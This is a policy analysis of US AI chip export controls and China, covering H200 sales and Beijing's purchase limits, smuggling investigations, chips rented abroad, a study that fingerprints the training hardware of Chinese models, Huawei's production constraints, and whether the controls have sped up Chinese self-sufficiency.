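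With the H200 scarce, Chinese companies have turned to weaker chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a processor for professional workstations, at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They want the cards mainly for inference, because Nvidia did not design them to be linked in the large numbers that training requires. One source said customers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which for these three would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Commercial deliveries begin in early 2027. The same companies showed little interest in the comparable 6000D in 2025, when they still hoped Washington would approve a better chip.

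### Why Beijing turns down chips that Washington will sell

Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026 that China had bought no H200s "because they chose not to". Brookings offers four reasons. Chinese officials want to build up domestic chipmakers, and large H200 purchases would take customers from them. Officials also no longer trust American supply after Washington's reversals over the H20, and fear losing the H200 once Chinese companies have built their systems around it. Brookings also says that Chinese companies can manage without American chips, and that Beijing cares more about spreading adequate AI through the economy than about having the best model.

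The first reason has a precedent. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Officials knew that shops and customers would have worse service in the meantime. According to the Brookings account, they are making the same trade-off with chips, accepting weaker models now in return for a domestic chip supply later.

The claim that Chinese companies do not need American chips is much less convincing, because they tried to order two million H200s and they pay smugglers several times the official price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also have a commercial reason to avoid Huawei's chips, since Huawei competes with them in cloud computing. The companies and the government want different things, and the government has the final say on imports.

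In practice, Beijing appears to be limiting purchases of H200s rather than banning them. CNA reports that officials were prepared to let developers buy some H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. An earlier proposal, described by Business Standard, would have required companies to buy a fixed proportion of domestic chips with every H200 order. Either arrangement would give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers while letting the leading developers train on better hardware.

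Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken one argument against selling the chips to China and one argument for it. Rush Doshi feared that H200 exports might decide the AI race, but Beijing has so far admitted only a fraction of what its companies wanted. The Trump administration hoped that sales would keep Huawei from taking the Chinese market, but Nvidia can't compete there with chips that Chinese officials won't let in.

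### Smuggling

Any estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China depends on scattered cases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle figure is right, smuggling in 2024 brought in a larger number of advanced chips than licensed H200 sales did in the quarter to October 2026, but at the lowest figure it was a minor problem. The range is too wide to show whether the controls were failing.

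Some of the operations alleged in criminal cases since then are large. The Justice and Commerce Departments say prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations involving "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes the recent arrest of a Californian man accused of sending China more than $300 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, a common arrangement, that case would involve about 7,300 chips. These remain allegations until a court convicts someone. The cases also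 leave out whatever investigators have missed, so the true volume could be far larger than their total.

Reuters reviewed dozens of documents in late 2025 and found that universities, research laboratories and data-centre operators in China had obtained Nvidia H200s before the United States allowed their sale, according to SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*. One professor in Beijing said openly that his laboratory had eight.

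By the end of October 2026, CNA reports, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the company is barred from selling to China at all, were priced at more than 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million). In December 2025, Nvidia's planned official price for an H200 module was only about 15% below the grey-market price.

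These prices support both sides of the argument over enforcement. Some buyers in China can evidently get banned Blackwell servers, but if smuggling were easy, more people would do it and the price would fall towards the official one. Demand for computing power has also risen sharply, so tighter enforcement may explain only part of the price increase.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The best-known investigation, into Singapore-based Megaspeed, shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from legal business. The company buys Nvidia chips and rents them to customers through data centres, and by late 2025 it was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Alibaba lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its biggest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, which relays reporting by Deutsche Welle and the Financial Times.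 At least on the usual reading of the rules before November 2026, Megaspeed could lawfully serve Alibaba from Malaysia, but sending the same chips on to China was illegal.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring detected possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, and the two departments confirmed it publicly in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* quotes their promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but they announced no charges. Singapore's police have had a separate investigation open since December 2025.

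The most serious allegation, published in October 2025, is that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. At $27,000 each, that would be about 74,000 H200s, or fewer chips if the shipments included more expensive Blackwells. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all export rules. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

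The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after its parent was added to the "no sell" list. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware, which also found that Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner. If Nvidia did have permission, one part of the department was approving shipments to a company that another part was investigating. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit could settle most of the question of whether the chips went to China, since any still in their racks in Malaysia did not.

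### Renting abroad

Renting avoids the border altogether, because only data and software travel between the Chinese developer and the foreign data centre.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent, but one project suggests the scale. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. They would give ByteDance the total processing performance (TPP) of about 82,000 H100s or H200s. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October totaled only slightly more, at about 89,000.

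Hindustan Times relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers and will serve a Chinese technology giant. Tom's Hardware cites Tencent's deal with the American company Oracle as a sign that renting to Chinese customers was not prohibited (*Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*).

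Brookings judged in June 2026 that the reported use of foreign data centres was "marginal" and did not show that China relied heavily on American chips. The ByteDance project alone makes this hard to accept. Brookings and Paul Triolo also argue that Chinese companies could replace rented Nvidia chips with domestic ones if they had to. They may be right, but that is a different claim, and it depends on how many good chips Chinese factories can make.

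ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells would total about 1.3 billion TPP, over a hundred times the licensing threshold in the November rule. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He had some reason to stress that the setback was shared, since investors will worry less if it also affects Tencent's competitors. But his remark still suggests that the rule restricts more than a marginal source of computing power. Chinese officials had warned Washington the week before that further limits would disrupt global supply chains.

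How much the rule reduces renting will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether Chinese customers move to data centres inside the United States.

### Did Chinese developers train on Blackwell chips?

American officials and several news organisations had claimed for months that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, and officials made the same claim about Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. None of them published technical evidence. When The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the story and called such smuggling far-fetched.

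On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that anyone can check. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. It concludes that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group were originally created on Blackwell hardware.

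The method relies on the first step of training, when software fills the model's parameters with random-looking numbers. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Because the model has billions of parameters, the chip divides the work among its processor cores, each of which runs 2,048 parallel threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers and fills its own positions in the model.

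The number of cores therefore affects which number goes to which position. In simplified form, a Hopper chip with 132 cores runs 270,336 threads. Their first numbers fill the first 270,336 positions, and their second numbers fill the next ones, so position 300,000 receives the second number from thread 29,664. A Blackwell B200 has 148 cores and 303,104 threads, so the same position receives the first number from thread 300,000. With the same seed, the two chips produce differently arranged models.

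| Chips | Cores | Threads | Models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, H100, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training overwrites almost all of these starting values but leaves a few nearly unchanged, such as the parameters for rare words and symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that would reproduce these nearly unchanged values. In a search that large, some combination will fit fairly well by chance. He calculates that the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest matches for the six models are between 49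 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

He then ran the process on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very close, and training had partly altered the remaining eight. An H100 reproduced none. With the older DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on H800s, an H100 recovered all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3.

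This is strong evidence about which chips generated the starting values. It doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges, because a developer could generate the values on one machine and train the model on another. The study's tests suggest that this is uncommon. DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result matched the disclosure every time. It is also hard to see why four companies would each start a new model on scarce Blackwells and then train it on worse chips.

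AMD's MI300X chip could also explain the arrangement, because an engineer can configure it to present 148 or 152 processing units. Unemployment Labs ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from finer details of the numbers and considers it very unlikely for the other five. Using the MI300X would not clear the companies anyway, because the United States also restricts its export to China.

Outside researchers have only begun to check the results. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, from the Vietnamese site Soha, reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified them. He did not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. DePue has published his code, but as of 14 November the public files covered five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had repeated all the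 tests on physical chips by that date. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports no comment from the four companies.

The number of chips is much less certain than their type. DePue estimated the arithmetic each training run needed from the size of the model and the amount of training text, then divided by what a Blackwell can do in two or three months. His best estimates for five of the models add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. An iXBT article gives about 12,000 for the same five, including 4,500 for Kimi K3, which Unemployment Labs puts at 2,000 to 3,000. Unemployment Labs says it is not confident in its estimates, and its outer limits for the five runs add up to 2,600 and 27,000 chips.

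Even the higher figures are far below the 36,000 Blackwells reported for ByteDance in Malaysia, so rented chips could easily explain the fingerprints. Smuggled chips could too, and the weights do not show where the chips were or who owned them. The study makes it very probable that leading Chinese developers had access to chips that Washington never agreed to sell them, but DePue states that his findings do not establish a breach of export controls.

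DeepSeek V4 may well have needed American chips for training, even though DeepSeek optimised it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Brookings cites V4 as proof that Chinese companies can work around the embargo, a popular argument that the study complicates. Running a model on Huawei hardware is inference, whereas the study's fingerprint concerns how the model was made. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of 4,000 popular open-weight models, notes that reports of DeepSeek training on Ascend are widespread but that DeepSeek has not confirmed them in its technical documents.

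Not every Chinese developer has switched. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun all match Hopper chips. The chips may be H800s bought legally before October 2023, but the method can't distinguish H800s from H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI processors, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in it.

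### Purchases by the Chinese military

Most of the evidence on military buyers comes from procurement documents. Records cited by The Free Press show PLA units trying to buy Nvidia chips for weapons systems. Brookings mentions further reports that institutions linked to the military still seek them. SlashGear says documents Reuters reviewed suggested that some H200s had reached military facilities.

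A tender shows what a buyer wants, but not whether a supplier delivered, how many chips arrived or what they were used for. Some analysts infer from the continuing demand that the Chinese military has no realistic alternative to Nvidia, but an engineer may ask for Nvidia because its software is familiar, and accept a Huawei chip if the order isn't filled. Triolo maintains that domestic chips now meet the military's needs. Neither side can cite a public count of the chips the military has.

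The smuggling estimates show why an army is harder to cut off than a frontier developer. Suppose enforcement had cut smuggling in 2024 by 90%, from the middle estimate of 140,000 chips to 14,000. A company hoping to train a frontier model on smuggled chips would have been in serious difficulty, but a weapons laboratory that wanted a few hundred could still have found them.

### Checking where a chip is

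Inspectors could investigate cases like Megaspeed's far more easily if chips reported their own location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The server checks the signature and uses the reply time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light.

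No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. A reply from Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so a late reply would be a reason to inspect the site but not proof of a crime.

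The check works only if the key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from an approved location on behalf of a chip that had been moved elsewhere. The exporter would also need trusted servers near its customers and an official willing to visit when a chip stopped replying. The check could cover chips already abroad only if a software update could add the function, and whoever holds a smuggled chip has no reason to install one.

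Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Blackwell chips meant for ByteDance would stay in Malaysia and pass every check while being used to train Chinese models.

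## Can China replace the chips, and have the controls sped it up?

China can make AI chips that run advanced models, but they are much slower than Nvidia's, and China cannot make enough of them, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). No developer has yet shown publicly that Chinese chips can train a frontier model from start to finish. American controls have probably led Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips and tools, but the controls have also made it harder for China to manufacture the best chips.

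### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The newest, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. That is half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, is about 8,000, more than three times the H20's and half the H200's.

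Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the better version of the 950, Nvidia's advantage per dollar is 3.4 to one in arithmetic, and it has none in memory bandwidth. Because bandwidth often limits inference, Huawei competes better in inference than in training.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

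Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says the Huawei system rivals Nvidia's GB200 system on some measures but costs $8 million, too much for smaller developers. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system. Distant chips will have to share network links, which may become congested. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system will work. Larger systems also use more chips, which are in short supply.

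Huawei has many domestic rivals. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a chip it compares to the H20. These companies add to China's total supply only if they use factory capacity and memory that Huawei would not have used.

### Manufacturing without the best machines

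Huawei depends on SMIC to manufacture its processors. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses an older type and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

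SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints them. A single defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, of which 70% work. If defects are spread evenly at random, the working share for a processor of area A is:

working share = 0.7^(A/137)

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres each. By the formula, 18% of processors that size would work. For the 950, Huawei reduced each processor to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the figure to 35%. More of the smaller processors also fit on a wafer, so each wafer yields about 3.3 times as many working ones. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company with an imperfect factory would choose smaller processors.

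Epoch AI's production totals imply that Huawei's 910C does about 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, while the 950, which replaced it, does 50%. Many of the 910C's processors came from TSMC, so Huawei's newer chip became slower on this measure as the company moved to Chinese manufacturing.

Production is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months to make similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

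Even so, processors are probably not the main limit on Huawei's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Its baseline plan for expanding Ascend production needed no more than 20,000. The Straits Times reports that SMIC is working at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. But the 98% figure combines advanced and older chips, and a memory shortage could also cause the delays.

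Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines of this kind will be ready for production before 2030.

Huawei is also learning to stack one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre in this year's phone chip. Most of the tools for bonding the layers fall outside the American controls, but Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI processors until 2030. These processors are larger and hotter than phone chips, which makes stacking much harder.

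### Memory limits output now

The controls of December 2024 cut Huawei off from legal imports of HBM, and China's own industry is only starting to make it. The leading Chinese producer is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory. Only 20% to 30% of its most advanced HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. In tests, the working parts performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027.

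Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. One version, the 950PR, reads 1.6 terabytes per second from its memory and is meant for the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's prompt. That stage requires a lot of arithmetic per piece of data, so slower memory delays it less. The other version, the 950DT, reads 4 terabytes per second and suits the second stage, in which the model writes its answer. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to phone memory, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM.

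### How many chips, and whose parts?

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is almost the same. Its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Source of memory |
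|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Many earlier Ascends also had foreign processors. SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million processors that Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two each. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

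The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is open to doubt. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that nobody has confirmed production at XMC, the smaller of the two suppliers in Epoch AI's model. The Wall Street Journal put Huawei's planned output of its latest chip at about 750,000, which matches output of the 950PR alone. DeepSeek says it uses 950DTs to serve customers, so at least some exist. If Chinese factories supplied no HBM, the total would fall to about 1.26 million.

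Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will have the combined power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, with an upper estimate of 6%. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory, smuggling or slower substitutes. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028.

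After that, growth could be rapid. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s. Epoch AI describes this as a rough calculation. Even in that scenario, Huawei would make less computing power in 2030 than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, which is the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

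### What Chinese chips have trained

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous collection of text and takes most of the computing power. In the second, post-training, they adjust the model with smaller sets of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips in 2025. It could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The reported problems were instability, slow connections between chips and weaknesses in CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training.

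By June 2026, a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen city government. The team says it updated every parameter, whereas developers often save computing power by training only a small set of added ones. If so, the chips could hold a very large model and keep exchanging the results needed to adjust it.

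This does not show that they could have made V4-Pro. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. A run that large usually requires far more chips to work together for weeks or months, so failures and slow connections delay the work much more. The announcement also omitted how long the work took, how efficiently the chips ran and whether the model improved. DeepSeek has not commented. The fingerprint study described earlier found that V4-Pro's starting values came from Nvidia Blackwell chips.

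Huawei also says the smaller V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. This is compatible with the Blackwell fingerprint in V4-Flash, which concerns only the model's starting values.

DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, will be a much better test. DeepSeek has been training it on Ascends, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal's *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, republished by Hindustan Times. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes this as a plan for 2027. DeepSeek may have begun with small trial runs, which would explain the difference. If it publishes the finished model's parameters, outside researchers can check them for signs of training on Nvidia chips, but they would still need DeepSeek's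 records to learn how many Ascends it used and how well they worked.

For now, the best candidate for a large model trained without Nvidia is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has no Nvidia fingerprint.

There is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can handle inference. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, and said these chips were already serving large numbers of users. The state-run Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* says the company reported revenue of 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but it would have little reason to run a popular service on chips that could not handle the work.

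### Did the controls speed this up?

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's replacement of foreign chips and tools. For decades, Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese products, but they preferred better foreign ones. Once Washington could cut off those foreign products at any time, buying from a weaker Chinese supplier became a sensible precaution.

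The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, replies that China began this effort well before the controls existed. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) cites a national chip investment fund created in 2014 and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan of 2015, and dates American semiconductor controls to after 2019. FDD argues that the controls slow the effort by denying China lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced design software.

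FDD is right about the origin of the programme, but the controls could still have sped it up. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to compare what happened after the controls with what would have happened without them. Data on spending, buyers and equipment could help.

If the controls prompted a greater effort from China, its public spending on chips should have risen faster after 2022 than before. CSIS puts public funding at $150 billion, but that total covers everything since 2014, so it cannot show whether growth sped up. Even yearly figures could be misread, because a rise in 2020 would predate the controls but could still be a response to earlier American restrictions on Huawei.

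The controls have probably helped Chinese makers of chipmaking tools win more of their home market. Before Washington tightened the controls, years of subsidies had left them with only 10% to 15% of it. CSIS reports that their share then rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and to 40% for tools that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it.

Other causes could explain part of the rise. Chinese tools improved over the same years, and Beijing gave direct orders. In 2024, for example, it reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. CSIS thinks the gains in etching and deposition probably came mostly from factories making older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly don't restrict. Those factories may have feared future restrictions or found Chinese tools cheaper. Comparing tools that Washington restricted with similar ones it did not would help separate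 these explanations, but neither CSIS nor FDD makes that comparison.

Chinese buyers have shifted heavily toward domestic AI chips, but only recently. The Straits Times cites an estimate that Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, so the claim that its share was zero that year probably describes only the later months. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to reach 50% in 2026. Eric Xu of Huawei says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, and that customers value a guaranteed supply even though the chips are slower (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*). He benefits from that message, but it fits CSIS's account. The same customers tried to order more than two million H200s, so many of them evidently bought Chinese chips because they could not get enough American ones.

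Equipment imports are the hardest evidence to interpret. If China were successfully replacing foreign tools, imports should fall even as its factories expanded. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were often still rising, but much less than they would have if Chinese factories had not been removing American tools from their production lines. China seems to have replaced some foreign tools while buying more of others. Imports may also have risen because factories were stockpiling before the next restriction. Neither CSIS nor FDD gives figures by tool type and year, which would help.

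CSIS also mentions that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022. The drop is weak evidence of the controls' effect, since Washington didn't introduce them until October.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei much as a tariff on a foreign competitor would. It brings Huawei customers, revenue and, above all, developers who find faults in its software. Huawei's CANN software is improving as a result, because DeepSeek has begun writing and publishing its own tools for it. A ban on lithography machines or HBM makes every Ascend chip slower or more expensive to produce.

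CSIS is therefore probably right that the controls increased demand for Chinese products, and FDD is probably right that they reduced China's ability to make the most advanced ones. For older chips and basic tools, the extra demand may well have mattered more, so China is likely to be further ahead than it would have been without the controls. For frontier AI chips, the loss of equipment and memory has almost certainly mattered more so far, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and additional customers don't increase CXMT's output this year.

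This could change as Chinese memory production grows. After the November rule on renting chips abroad, Chinese chip designers began working more closely with domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times he would rather treat the restrictions as "a window period to grow ourselves". Rui Ma, who runs a firm that studies Chinese technology, told the Wall Street Journal tighter limits could speed up China's efforts but that progress was "going to take a while".

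### Weaker now, stronger later

Controls that weaken China now but strengthen its chip industry later would still be worthwhile for the United States if the most important years came before China could supply itself. The table uses two possible dates for very powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the balance of power between countries, and two for Chinese self-sufficiency. China is self-sufficient when it can make enough good chips to train and run such AI. All four dates are illustrative assumptions.

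| | China self-sufficient in 2033 | China self-sufficient in 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI in 2029 | China is four years from self-sufficiency, so the controls limit it when this matters most. | China is thirteen years away, and the controls limit it for longer. |
| Very powerful AI in 2040 | China has supplied itself for seven years, so the controls no longer limit it. | China is two years away, so the controls still work, after eighteen years of lost American sales. |

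The dispute between CSIS and FDD over whether the controls speed up or delay China's chip self-sufficiency matters most if very powerful AI arrives between the two possible dates for self-sufficiency, such as 2033 and 2042. If it arrives in 2040, controls that had brought self-sufficiency forward from 2042 to 2033 would have removed the shortage Washington wanted, while controls that had delayed it from 2033 to 2042 would have created that shortage. If it arrives in 2029, the dispute hardly affects the decision, because China would be short of chips either way.

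China will become self-sufficient in chips gradually. Huawei's 2026 output is equal on paper to 880,000 H100s, or 88 times the ten-thousand-chip cluster in the earlier training example. If the software worked well enough, Beijing could assign a small part of that supply to one very large project long before China had enough chips for its whole economy. The controls would then limit how widely China could use powerful AI for longer than they limited its ability to build it.

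Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argues that the pace of AI progress favours looser controls. It responds to an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who wrote that decisions about chip controls depend largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or reaching a plateau. If superintelligence is achievable, they argue, Washington should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. Brookings replies that AI had levelled off by February 2026, with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. Without an imminent breakthrough to protect, it says, the controls mainly exclude American companies from the world's largest chip market and let Chinese rivals replace them.

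Later results contradict the claim of a plateau. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which humans can solve. The best score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One test can exaggerate progress, but Epoch AI's broader index of AI capabilities also rose steadily, by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

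Brookings is still right that if very powerful AI is decades away, the United States has less to gain from denying China chips today. Rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, but Brookings can no longer assume that very powerful AI is decades away.

As further evidence, Brookings says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, built its GLM-5 model entirely with domestic chips. But the fingerprint study found signs of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest Zhipu model it could examine. Although that model may not have been GLM-5, Brookings needs stronger support for its claim.

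Even if very powerful AI is a long way off, selling China more chips may not slow its move to domestic ones. FDD argues that Beijing will not allow lasting dependence on American technology whatever Washington does, and China's limits on H200 purchases support this. Those limits reserve customers for Huawei, just as an American ban would. Controls on equipment and HBM, by contrast, restrict what Huawei can make without giving it customers. Brookings argues only for selling chips, so a government that expected very powerful AI to arrive late could accept that argument and still refuse to sell China chipmaking machines.

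## How large is the gap in computing power?

The United States probably has between seven and twelve times as much AI computing power as China, and its share of the chips added in 2026 was probably larger. Other published estimates range from three to 49 times. They differ mostly because analysts may count the number of chips or the calculations those chips can perform, all installed chips or only those added in one year, and the chips located in a country or those its companies own or use.

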